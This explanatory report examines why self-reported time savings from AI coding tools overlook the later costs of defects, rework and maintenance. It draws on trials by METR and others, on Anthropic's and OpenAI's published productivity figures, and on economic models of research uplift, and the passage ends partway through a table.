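# Why self-reported AI savings miss the later cost of defects and rework

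## What does it mean to say that AI saves time?

AI coding tools write software on request, using large language models trained on large amounts of text and code. The simpler tools, usually called assistants, suggest the next lines while a developer types. With a coding agent, the developer describes a task, and the agent edits the files and submits a proposed change. GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Devin, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code all work this way. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), a review of 45 studies, reports that 84% of professional developers had adopted an AI coding tool by 2025 or wanted to.

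Organisations that use AI in their own work (deployers, as distinct from the firms that sell the tools) usually express the benefit as hours saved or tasks finished. These figures are often self-reported, meaning that the employees or the company estimated the gain themselves and nobody checked it against a measured comparison. They mostly cover the writing of code, but software continues to cost money for years afterwards, and the people who do the later work are often not the people who reported the saving.

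### One change, from request to upkeep

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers correct a delivery address after they have ordered. A product manager writes the request. A developer with an AI tool drafts the code in forty minutes, work that would once have taken an afternoon, and opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the team's shared code. A colleague reads it, asks for a couple of corrections and approves it. The developer merges it into the shared code, and the company releases it to the live site that evening.

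Two days later, customers begin to complain. If the warehouse had already started packing an order, the site shows the new address but the parcel goes to the old one. An engineer removes the feature. Somebody traces the cause, the developer writes a corrected version, a colleague reviews that too, and support staff spend the week on refunds. The new version works, but when the shop changes courier a year later, a different developer finds three slightly different copies of the rules for a valid address and has to edit them all.

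Most reports of savings cover the forty minutes, or at best everything up to the merge. Counting merged pull requests leaves out everything after the merge. Change lead time, a common measure of speed, extends a little further. *DORA's software delivery performance metrics* (Harvey) defines it as the time between a developer committing code to the project's history and that code running in the live system. DORA, Google Cloud's research programme on how teams deliver software, has other measures that do cover failures, but a change can have a short lead time and still misdirect many parcels.

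Researchers have tended to stop measuring early too. Of the 27 papers in Wittig and colleagues' review that explicitly set out to measure productivity, 17 were one-off studies and only six followed people over a long period. *ACEM* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate the cost of building software with agents, criticizes productivity studies in its literature review for measuring the reduction in human effort but leaving out the long-term maintenance of the code.

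A measure of time saved that stops at the merge misses the later cost of fixing any defects that review didn't catch. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) used an automatic quality checker to compare the code before and after 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents, and concluded that a successful merge is not a reliable sign of quality. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) took agents' merged pull requests in popular open-source projects and searched the next 30 days for later fixes to the same files. Human annotators and a language model then judged whether each fix corrected the earlier change. Of the merges, 22.9% had a possible fix and 4.5% had a verified one. Half of the fixes within the 30 days came in the first week.

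This method found no repair within a month for about nineteen merges in twenty, so the parcel story is worse than most. The roughly one in twenty that did need repair is a minimum, as Takerngsaksiri and colleagues point out, because the method misses slower repairs and repairs made in other files. It also doesn't count upkeep.

Most of the money spent on software goes to maintenance. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites an older analysis by the software economist Barry Boehm that put maintenance at around 70% of the total cost of software. GAO, Congress's audit office, says in *Information Technology* (2025) that US federal agencies spend more than $100 billion a year on information technology and have typically reported that about 80% of it goes to operating and maintaining existing systems. Both shares include costs unrelated to defects.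 Maintenance includes adapting sound code to new needs, the federal figure includes the cost of running the machines, and several of the systems that GAO singled out are more than fifty years old. Still, a tool that slightly raised or lowered maintenance costs could affect a budget more than one that halved drafting time.

### Defects, incidents and debt

The shop's bad week contains several different kinds of trouble, which people often run together as "bugs" or "quality".

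A defect is a flaw in a piece of work that makes it fall short of its requirements, as defined in the standard glossary for software testers, which the testing company imbus reproduces. A defect exists from the moment someone writes it, but it can cause no harm for years. An incident is a failure in a live system that disrupts users or needs an urgent repair. Not every incident comes from a defect in a recent change. DORA renamed and narrowed one of its measures in 2023 because the old measure combined failures that a team had caused by changing its software with failures from other causes, such as a power cut at a data centre (Harvey, 2026, *A history of DORA’s software delivery metrics*).

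A revert, which undoes an earlier merged change, is the crudest kind of repair and the easiest to count. Rework is broader and covers all the time people spend correcting or redoing something they had treated as finished. DORA long estimated rework from the share of releases that needed an urgent fix or a rollback (a return to the previous version). In 2024 it added a direct measure, the share of releases that were unplanned and made to fix bugs. That measure still counts releases rather than hours, and it would not include the shop's refunds.

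Code churn is code that someone changes or deletes soon after it was written, but there is no agreed definition of "soon". GitClear (2024), a company that analyses code histories, defines churn as the percentage of lines that developers revert or update less than two weeks after writing them. Rahman and colleagues describe another study that counts follow-up edits to a pull request's most-changed file over 90 days. Two studies can therefore report different churn for the same project without either being wrong. Churn is also ambiguous because it rises whether a developer is polishing yesterday's draft or fixing a mistake.

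Technical debt is the hardest of these to see. According to his own list of *Papers, Talks and Position Statements*, Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor in a 1992 report on a financial program. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt," he wrote, meaning that a little of it speeds up development if the team soon pays it back with a rewrite. *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management* (Wiese, 2026) gives the definition researchers later settled on: design or code choices that are convenient in the short term but make future changes more costly or impossible. Repayment is the work of removing the weakness, and interest is the extra effort everyone spends until then. If nobody changes the system again, there is no interest. In one of Wiese's examples, a developer expects a job to take two days but needs two weeks because old debt forces a redesign.

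According to Wiese, developers recognise the debt, while business managers recognise the deadline pressure that causes it and the late delivery that follows. Because the managers do not see the debt itself, they cannot connect the two. These managers are often the people who read the report on hours saved.

| Term | In the shop's case | When people usually notice |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | The code updates the website and not the warehouse | Any time from review onwards, or never |
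| Incident | Parcels go to old addresses | Hours or days after release |
| Revert | An engineer takes the feature out | Hours or days after the trouble starts |
| Rework | The developer writes it again, a colleague reviews it again | Days to weeks |
| Code churn | Lines from the first version disappear within days | Within two weeks, on GitClear's definition |
| Technical debt | Address rules exist in three copies | Months or years later, at the next change |

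A company that surveys its staff at the end of a three-month trial could in principle learn about everything in this table except the last row. If it surveys them after each task, it will learn about almost none of it.

### Four things that "productivity" can mean

Apart from the question of timing, people who say that AI makes developers more productive may mean different things. Wittig and colleagues counted 187 distinct measures across the 45 papers they reviewed, and a typical study used about five. For this report, the measures fall into four groups: task speed, output volume, the output's value to the organisation, and its lifetime cost.

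These can point in opposite directions. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. The work goes far faster than it would have without AI and adds one more finished product, so it does well on speed and volume. But the dashboard isn't very important to the project, so its value is close to nothing. It also has a whole-life cost, because the data will change format some day and somebody will have to fix the dashboard or work out whether it is safe to delete. METR (2026) uses the term "Cadillac task" for a job that people take on only because AI has made it quick.

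In METR's early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI, while the median answers on the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. The exact figures may be unreliable because they are self-reports from a convenience sample (about 2% of the people METR emailed replied). The gap between speed and value is the more interesting result, and METR had predicted it.

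A small calculation by METR shows where the gap comes from. In it, an engineer works eight hours a day. Before AI, each document and each pull request takes an hour, and the engineer completes four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents, and the engineer now completes four documents and eight pull requests a day. How much has AI helped?

- Take the old day's work. It used to need eight hours and now needs six, a gain of 33%.
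- Take the new day's work. It needs eight hours now and would once have needed twelve, a gain of 50%.
- Take value, and suppose it equals the square root of documents times pull requests, so that a pile of one is worth little without the other. It rises from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 41%.

Measuring by the old day's work understates the benefit because it ignores the engineer's freedom to do more of the tasks AI has sped up. Measuring by the new day's work overstates it, because without AI nobody would have chosen to write eight pull requests. With a larger speed-up, where AI cuts a five-hour pull request to one hour, the figures are 67% for the old day's work, 200% for the new day's work and 124% for value. All three assume that people know how much AI speeds up each task and divide their time accordingly, and METR warns that the ordering can break down when they don't. The example also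 counts half an hour for a pull request whether or not it comes back broken the following week, so even the value figure leaves out later rework.

Volume is the hardest of the four to interpret, because agents produce so much of it. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated on standard economic assumptions that coding agents more than double research output. The gain is less than eightfold because coding is only part of the job. Some of his colleagues disagree with his estimate. His calculation also assumes that each new line matches the older code in quality and wordiness, which is what people dispute when they argue about later defects and rework.

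Practitioners notice the same problem without any modelling. In the interviews for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), one participant could not put a monetary value on the extra lines of code and considered code volume a warning signal, not a suitable target. Another said of AI's quick output that "individual speed can slow down the entire project team", because other people have to review and maintain it. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that engineers often regard code as a liability, since running software costs far more than building it, and on that view more code for the same value is a loss.

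### Gross and net saving

The gross saving is the time that AI saves while someone produces a piece of work. For the shop, that is an afternoon minus forty minutes. The net saving is what remains after subtracting any added checking, rework, failures and upkeep, along with the cost of the tool. The person using AI notices the gross saving immediately, but the deductions come later, in other people's working hours.

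AI can also reduce later work. It can find a bug before release that a tired reviewer would have missed, write tests that nobody had time for, or explain old code to the developer who has to change it. In those cases, the gross figure understates the time saved.

Some evidence contradicts the idea that AI-written code always needs redoing. Rahman and colleagues followed 854,139 lines of code in 215 open-source projects for at least five months, comparing lines from human-written pull requests with lines from agents. Code from agents that a developer supervised, mostly Copilot, tended to go unmodified for longer than human code. Rerunning the comparison in dozens of ways changed the size of this difference but not its direction. For Devin, which works with much less supervision, the direction depended on the method. Long survival isn't quite the same as quality, since code can also last because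 nobody uses it or dares to touch it.

More bug fixes after AI-labelled changes do not necessarily mean more rework. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study inside one company, engineers opened a bug fix within seven days of an AI-labelled change 5.3 percentage points more often than after their other changes. They also followed AI-labelled changes with new features 4.8 points more often, which defects would not explain. When the study estimated directly how far the rise in fixes exceeded the rise in features, it got 0.3 points, well within chance. The engineers may simply have been busier, and a company that counted only the fixes could have mistaken that for rework. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the study could not match each fix to the change it repaired.

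Even when repairs are needed, counting them may not show how much they cost. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents' merged changes needed fixing more often than people's, but also that the same agent opened 69.6% of the verified fixes. If an agent breaks something and fixes it in ten minutes under light supervision, the failure count rises but the cost may barely change. If the failure reaches customers first, as it did at the shop, a quick fix does little to make up for the harm.

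InfoQ (2026) reports that DORA's research links AI adoption to greater individual effectiveness and better code quality, but also to less stable releases, which DORA's financial model counts as a cost.

Whether hours saved is a good enough measure depends on the size and direction of the costs and savings that self-reports leave out. If these are small, it is good enough. If they are large but raise costs at some companies and lower them at others, any single company's figure would be unreliable, while the average across many companies would be about right. Self-reports would mislead systematically only if the omissions were large and mostly in one direction. They would overstate the saving if they mostly left out added costs, and understate it if AI mostly made later work cheaper.

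## How do companies arrive at the savings they report?

Companies can log the code their staff merge, but they have to estimate how many hours the work would have taken without AI. They mostly do this by asking staff, counting output, comparing heavy users of AI tools with light ones, or having a language model read and judge the work.

The easiest method is to ask developers. DX, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, asks them how many hours AI saves them each week, and in late 2025 it reported an average of about 3.6. Other surveys ask for a multiple, such as "three times as fast". The different units hide how far apart the answers are. A developer who saves 3.6 hours in a 40-hour week does work that would once have taken 43.6 hours, a gain of 9%, while one whose output has quadrupled does 160 hours' worth. Surveys can capture things that logs don't, such as whether a finished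 job was worth doing. But respondents have to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI, which METR has found people do badly, and they cannot report the hours a colleague will spend on repairs next month. DX's customers are managers who need a number to justify their AI spending, so DX benefits from providing one, though it is less clear that it benefits from a high one.

Counts of merged lines or pull requests come from telemetry, the records that work systems keep automatically, so they don't depend on anyone's memory. But they measure only volume, and repairs increase them. When the online shop merged its faulty address feature, removed it and merged a corrected version, the team's pull request count would have risen by three.

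Some companies compare the output of developers who use AI heavily with that of developers who use it lightly. Selection effects can distort this comparison, because the keenest developers may have produced more all along, and people may use AI more in weeks when they have more to do. Following the same people over time removes some of this distortion, but other changes during that time can also affect output. OpenAI found that experiments per active researcher hit a record in August 2026, and that the rise coincided with greater use of Codex. Available computing power also grew substantially, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from the agents.

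Companies have only recently begun using AI to evaluate agents' work. They give a language model the transcript of a session between a person and an agent, and use it to assess whether the agent succeeded or estimate how long a person would have taken. The model can process many more sessions than a manager could read. But its score is based only on the transcript, so it doesn't reflect a fault that customers find days later.

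### Anthropic's eightfold rise

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how AI is speeding up AI development and uses three of these methods. Its best-known figure, an eightfold rise in code merged per engineer per day, is a count. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude, Anthropic's family of models, started running code as well as suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as agents worked alone for longer. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code appeared in February 2025.

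Anthropic compares today's output with 2021–2025 at the start of the article, but with 2024 alone further down. An eightfold gain over the longer period would be the bigger claim, because output had already started to rise in 2025. Anthropic adds that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, and that eightfold is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It also says that it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes one reason to pad code.

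Some of the work behind the eightfold figure would never have happened without AI. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. A company could report that as four years of work saved, but Anthropic says this was long-deferred work that nobody would otherwise have done, so it freed nobody's time. The benefit is that fewer errors occur, which saves later work that a line count doesn't measure.

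As evidence that the code works, Anthropic has a Claude model review Claude Code sessions and mark a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Anthropic also says its staff now correct the agent or take over from it less often than a year ago. Both measures cover only the session itself, and Anthropic publishes no figure for how often staff later rewrote or reverted the code.

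Another of Anthropic's tests shows how much such scores depend on which transcripts are included. Its researchers picked 129 moments at which a human had taken a wrong turn in an investigation and asked models what they would have done next. A judge that knew how the session ended preferred the suggestion from Mythos Preview, the company's newest model at the time, to the human's choice 64% of the time. When Anthropic repeated the exercise on 127 moments where the human had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. Anthropic says it picked the first set for the humans' mistakes, and presents the 64% as a way to track models over time.

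Anthropic's evidence on whether other engineers can understand and build on the code is opinion. Many staff believe that Claude's code was worse than human code at Anthropic in late 2025 and is now roughly as good. Anthropic concedes that not all staff agree, but elsewhere in the article it makes the same statement without that qualification. It has firmer evidence that AI can reduce later costs. Claude now reviews every proposed change before the merge, and Anthropic found in a retrospective test that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

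Anthropic sells Claude Code, so these figures also serve as advertising. Tom's Hardware noted in *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* that the article appeared days after the company filed to go public.

### What eight times the code is worth

Suppose the eightfold count is right. How much more does a researcher get done? Kwa, whose estimate of more than double came up earlier, worked this out in July 2026. He treats research as the product of two inputs, code and everything else (thinking, writing, running experiments, talking to colleagues), and weights each by the share of time it took before AI. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas production function:

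Y = C^β × E^(1−β)

Here Y is research output, C is the amount of code, E is the amount of everything else, and β is the share of working time spent on coding before AI. If AI multiplies C by 8 and leaves E unchanged, Y rises by a factor of 8^β. If coding took half the time, β is 0.5 and Y rises by a factor of about 2.83.

The estimated uplift depends heavily on the assumption that coding took half the time. Kwa chose half because it is roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is quite unsure of it. The uplift would be 2, the cube root of 8, if coding had taken a third of the time, and 4 if it had taken two-thirds.

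The uplift depends much less than the coding speed-up on how easily code can substitute for other work. If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers would move time out of coding as it got faster. Merging eight times as much code would then take a speed-up of about 23 times per hour, at the strong end of what Kwa finds plausible. If code substitutes easily for other work, researchers would spend nearly all day coding, and a speed-up of 4.8 times would be enough. The uplift is 2.75 in the first case and 2.91 in the second. These are close partly by luck, because the effect of substitution almost cancels out when code output rises by a factor close to e² (about 7.4), and the rise here is 8.

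Kwa doubts that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and allowing for that lowers his estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI code may also be wordier. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where AI was allowed as on tasks where it wasn't. Kwa calls the central figure of 1.83 "sketchy", but dividing by it reduces an eightfold rise to about 4.4 times. He doesn't think wordiness can explain much more than a factor of two. Anthropic's output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times a quarter later, and AI was already writing most of the code before that jump.

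Some of the new code was also hardly needed. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete redo of a project's statistics for one sanity check. He suggests such code might be worth 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. The table uses the simple square-root formula to account for these doubts. The third and fourth rows use an illustrative case in which half of the new output is worth a tenth as much as ordinary code.

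| Assumption about the new code | Effective rise in code | Uplift, with half of time spent coding |
|---|---|---|
| Each line is worth as much as before | 8 | 2.83 |
| AI code is 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4 | 2.09 |
| Half of it is worth a tenth as much | 4.4 | 2.10 |
| Both | 2.4 | 1.55 |

The discounts in the last two rows may be too large, because the formula already assumes that each extra line is worth less than the one before. Kwa's estimate assumes that AI gives no help outside coding. If AI also made the rest of the job 1.3 times as productive, 2.83 would rise to 3.22. His central estimate is about 2.5, though his colleagues also disagree about his assumptions.

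Kwa lists five ways in which the true uplift could be below two, and later repair isn't among them. The same formula gives a rough estimate of its effect. Suppose the share of merged lines that replace faulty lines merged shortly before is ten percentage points higher than it was before AI. The faulty lines were worth nothing, so the effective rise in code output is 7.2-fold instead of eightfold. Suppose too that finding and clearing up the faults uses a tenth of the time for everything else. Uplift then falls from 2.83 to about 2.55. If the eightfold figure is anywhere near right, rework on that scale would reduce Anthropic's gain but not cancel it. On the same assumptions, a company whose code output had risen by 20% would lose its entire gain, with uplift falling from about 1.10 to 0.99.

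Kwa's figure is for the researcher, not the company. Research at an AI lab also needs computing power, which coding agents don't supply. In a formula by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. With that formula, an uplift of 2.83 for researchers speeds up the whole company by a factor of about 1.77. That may be why Anthropic could say in April 2026 that AI had fallen "well short" of doubling its overall pace of progress, and two months later report eight times the code.

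### Asking the staff

Anthropic's fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing around four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI model. The question was cautious because it covered the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway and left out work they would not have done without AI.

Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. It suspects that many respondents did not think hard about their biases, and it cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Still, it calls the overall claim plausible.

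In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt takes the 4x claim literally. He asks whether Anthropic would be as well off if it lost AI entirely but every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings, without tiring. He thinks it very unlikely that AI gives Anthropic that much. Respondents may have meant something narrower, such as writing four times as much code or working four times as fast on tasks that suit AI, and it isn't clear from the median answer which they meant.

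METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of how staff used Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

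Anthropic had opposite interests in the survey and the poll. A low estimate of what AI can do is reassuring in a safety report, while a high one is impressive to investors or in an article about how fast AI is advancing. A company that writes the questions and publishes only a summary of the answers can bias the results in either direction, even unintentionally.

### An outside assessment

METR later measured Anthropic's progress independently and reported the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though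 Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR's assessment estimates how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, not hours saved or code produced. It uses an index that combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it.

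This measure accounts for later defects and rework better than any survey or count does. If Anthropic's researchers had lost most of their saved hours to repairing bad code, the models should have improved more slowly, whether or not anyone recorded the repairs. The measure still misses weaknesses in the code that will cause trouble only after October 2026. It also reflects everything else that affects progress, so METR had to estimate AI's share of the acceleration. It guessed about 80% and called the judgment substantially uncertain.

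METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the computing power used for experiments matters too. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. This argument is based on Anthropic's incentives, not on measurements of what it did.

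Readers cannot settle the dispute, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of what it had seen but could not describe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be so, but outsiders have to take METR's word for it. METR is also under some pressure. It acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions, and that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

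Roughly twice the earlier rate is also a threshold that Anthropic set in its safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of its report. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". By November, Anthropic had stated in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who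 works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks the company has already passed it.

### OpenAI's failures and bills

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but that overall progress would probably not keep up with those measures. It also reported that agents ran for about 3.1 working days for every day a researcher worked. Klarna, the payments company, similarly expressed its customer-service chatbot's work as a number of full-time staff. Such figures measure how long the machines were busy, and eWeek noted that OpenAI had not shown that 3.1 times the running time gives 3.1 times the research. In the six months before the report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight human hours done by OpenAI's agents had needed at least one human intervention.

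The November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), is more useful for working out a net saving because it reports how often agents failed and what they cost. In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code for inference (running finished models for users).

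The failures matter because somebody has to read an attempt before finding out that it's no good. Suppose a researcher hands over ten three-hour tasks and spends half an hour checking each result. At a 46% success rate, the agents do 13.8 hours of work the researcher would otherwise have done, and checking takes five hours, so the saving is 8.8 hours. At 79% it is 18.7 hours, and at 25% it is 2.5. If the researcher remembered only the successes and the time spent checking them, the savings would appear to be 11.5, 19.8 and 6.3 hours. Self-reports of that kind would overstate the saving most when the success rate is lowest.

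The price of the tool also reduces the saving. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the top of the range at $23,000 a day. To break even at $2,400 a day, AI would have to replace eight hours of work by someone who costs $300 an hour, or produce extra work of equal value. OpenAI does not pay list prices for its own models, so its real cost is lower, but a customer working the same way would pay close to list price.

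OpenAI sells these agents, so it benefits from a high success rate and from the impression that serious researchers spend thousands of dollars a day on them. A 75% failure rate doesn't obviously help sales, which makes that number easier to believe than most. But these figures count a task as a success when an agent completes it, and the code can still fail later.

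## How well can people judge the time AI saves them?

One employee's estimate of the time AI saved is hard to check because nobody does the same job twice, once with AI and once without. Researchers can measure the average time saved with a controlled trial, which randomly assigns tasks or people to a group with AI or a group without it and compares how long the work takes. If they also ask participants how much time AI saved, they can calculate the perception gap, which is the difference between the estimated and measured savings.

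### METR's trial of early 2025

METR ran such a trial between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour to do work they wanted to do for the project anyway.

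Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and broke up any that would take more than about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because the list came first, the coin flip could not influence which tasks were on it. When AI was allowed, developers could pick any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the strongest models of the time. Developers recorded their own working time, including time spent on changes that a reviewer asked for.

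The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. They forecast beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and estimated afterward that it had cut it by 20%. But the tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, this is equivalent to believing it took 80 minutes with AI when it took 119.

Outsiders' predictions were worse. METR described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists and offered them up to $50 or $100 for an accurate prediction. On average, the economists predicted a time saving of 39% and the machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

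The 19% comes from a regression that adjusts for the difficulty of each task:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the variation the formula doesn't explain. A rise of 19% corresponds to a β of about 0.17. Dividing the average time with AI by the average time without it gives a larger slowdown, 34%, because the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder. Other reasonable estimates of the effect also showed a slowdown.

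The developers misjudged the effect of AI on their speed, but they could usually tell a long task from a short one. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. They also recorded their time accurately. On the tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% measured by the length of the recordings and 24% by the developers' own records.

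### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues used the recordings, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks to examine 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them more on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were large and old. The tools were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the result and doing it by hand. Much of what a contributor needed to know wasn't written down, so the models had no access to it.

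The evidence was mixed or missing for ten more explanations, including slow responses from the models and developers' lack of skill with the tools. It went against the remaining six. For example, cheating was rare, as the researchers found AI use in three of 54 recordings of tasks where it was not allowed. They call all these findings suggestive because the groups of tasks they compared were small.

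The trial was small, with only sixteen developers, and its interval only just excludes no effect. The developers knew their own code unusually well, and the results are consistent with large savings on new projects or unfamiliar code, according to the paper. Fewer than half had used Cursor before. The only developer who reported more than 50 hours of experience with it seemed to work about 25% faster with AI, but a second developer later admitted to misreporting their experience, and the gain fell to roughly nothing when their tasks were included. Developers who rely heavily on AI may also have been less willing to join. This problem became so serious in a follow-up trial that METR (2026) called the results unreliable and said the estimated speed-up was probably too low.

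Most of the tasks date from February and March 2025, and agents have improved so much since then that the slowdown no longer holds. The misjudgement may have lasted longer, since it concerns people more than models. But a gap of 39 points among 16 developers does not show that a company's staff in late 2026 misjudge their time savings by the same amount, or in the same direction.

### A trial in which people guessed too low

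An earlier trial, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), found an error in the opposite direction. The researchers hired 95 freelance programmers through Upwork in May and June 2022 and asked them all to write the same simple web server in JavaScript. A random 45 got GitHub Copilot. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. The clock stopped when the program passed 12 automatic tests.

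Thirty-five people in each group finished. They took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without, a saving of 55.8% (confidence interval 21% to 89%). But when asked how much Copilot had helped, its users gave an average estimate of 35%.

The shortfall may be larger than it looks, because the paper treats the 35% as a productivity gain. Finishing in 71 minutes instead of 161 means working about 2.26 times as fast, a productivity gain of 126%. Whether the 35% refers to time saved or productivity gained, the freelancers underestimated the benefit. Several of the researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sell Copilot. The trial did not measure code quality beyond the 12 tests, so the 55.8% saving on this single exercise does not subtract any time spent fixing defects later.

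Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, attributes the two trials' different results to the complexity of the work. The web server was a short, self-contained exercise, while METR's developers had to fit changes into very large projects with high standards. That explains the difference in speed better than the difference in how developers judged AI's effect on their speed.

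After watching a one-minute video about Copilot, the freelancers who worked without it estimated that it would have helped them by 35% on average, the same figure given by those who had used it for an hour. METR's developers hardly changed their estimate either, moving from 24% to 20%. Across the two trials, the average estimate stayed between 20% and 35%, while the measured effect ranged from 19% more time to 56% less. Participants may have been reporting how useful they expected AI to be. Neither trial tested this directly, but if it is right, a staff survey could show a similar saving at a company where AI helps a lot and at one where it helps very little.

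### What surveys can record

METR's early 2026 survey of technical workers has the same weakness, and METR looked for signs of it. The median answers were three times the speed but only 1.4 to 2 times the value. On one question about value, the median was 2 times for March 2026 and 1.3 times for March 2025, which respondents estimated in retrospect. The 1.3 figure is similar to what the developers in METR's trial believed at about that time, when AI was slowing them down. But the survey covered many other kinds of work, so its respondents may have been right about themselves.

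METR's own staff gave lower estimates of AI's value than any other group. They knew about the trial, and METR leans weakly towards thinking that this made their estimates more accurate. It also says that they may have overcorrected, or that their work may differ from other people's.

METR also examined the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two had public work done with AI that METR could look at, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others described work that METR doubted agents could do. One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought the gain was more in volume than in value. The other two gave too little detail to judge. These were the most extreme answers in the sample, so they don't show that the median is wrong.

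Wider research points the same way. Wittig and colleagues took 167 results from studies that explicitly examined productivity and separated those based on people's perceptions from those based on objective measures such as recorded times.

| Direction of result | Perceived measures (90 results) | Objective measures (77 results) |
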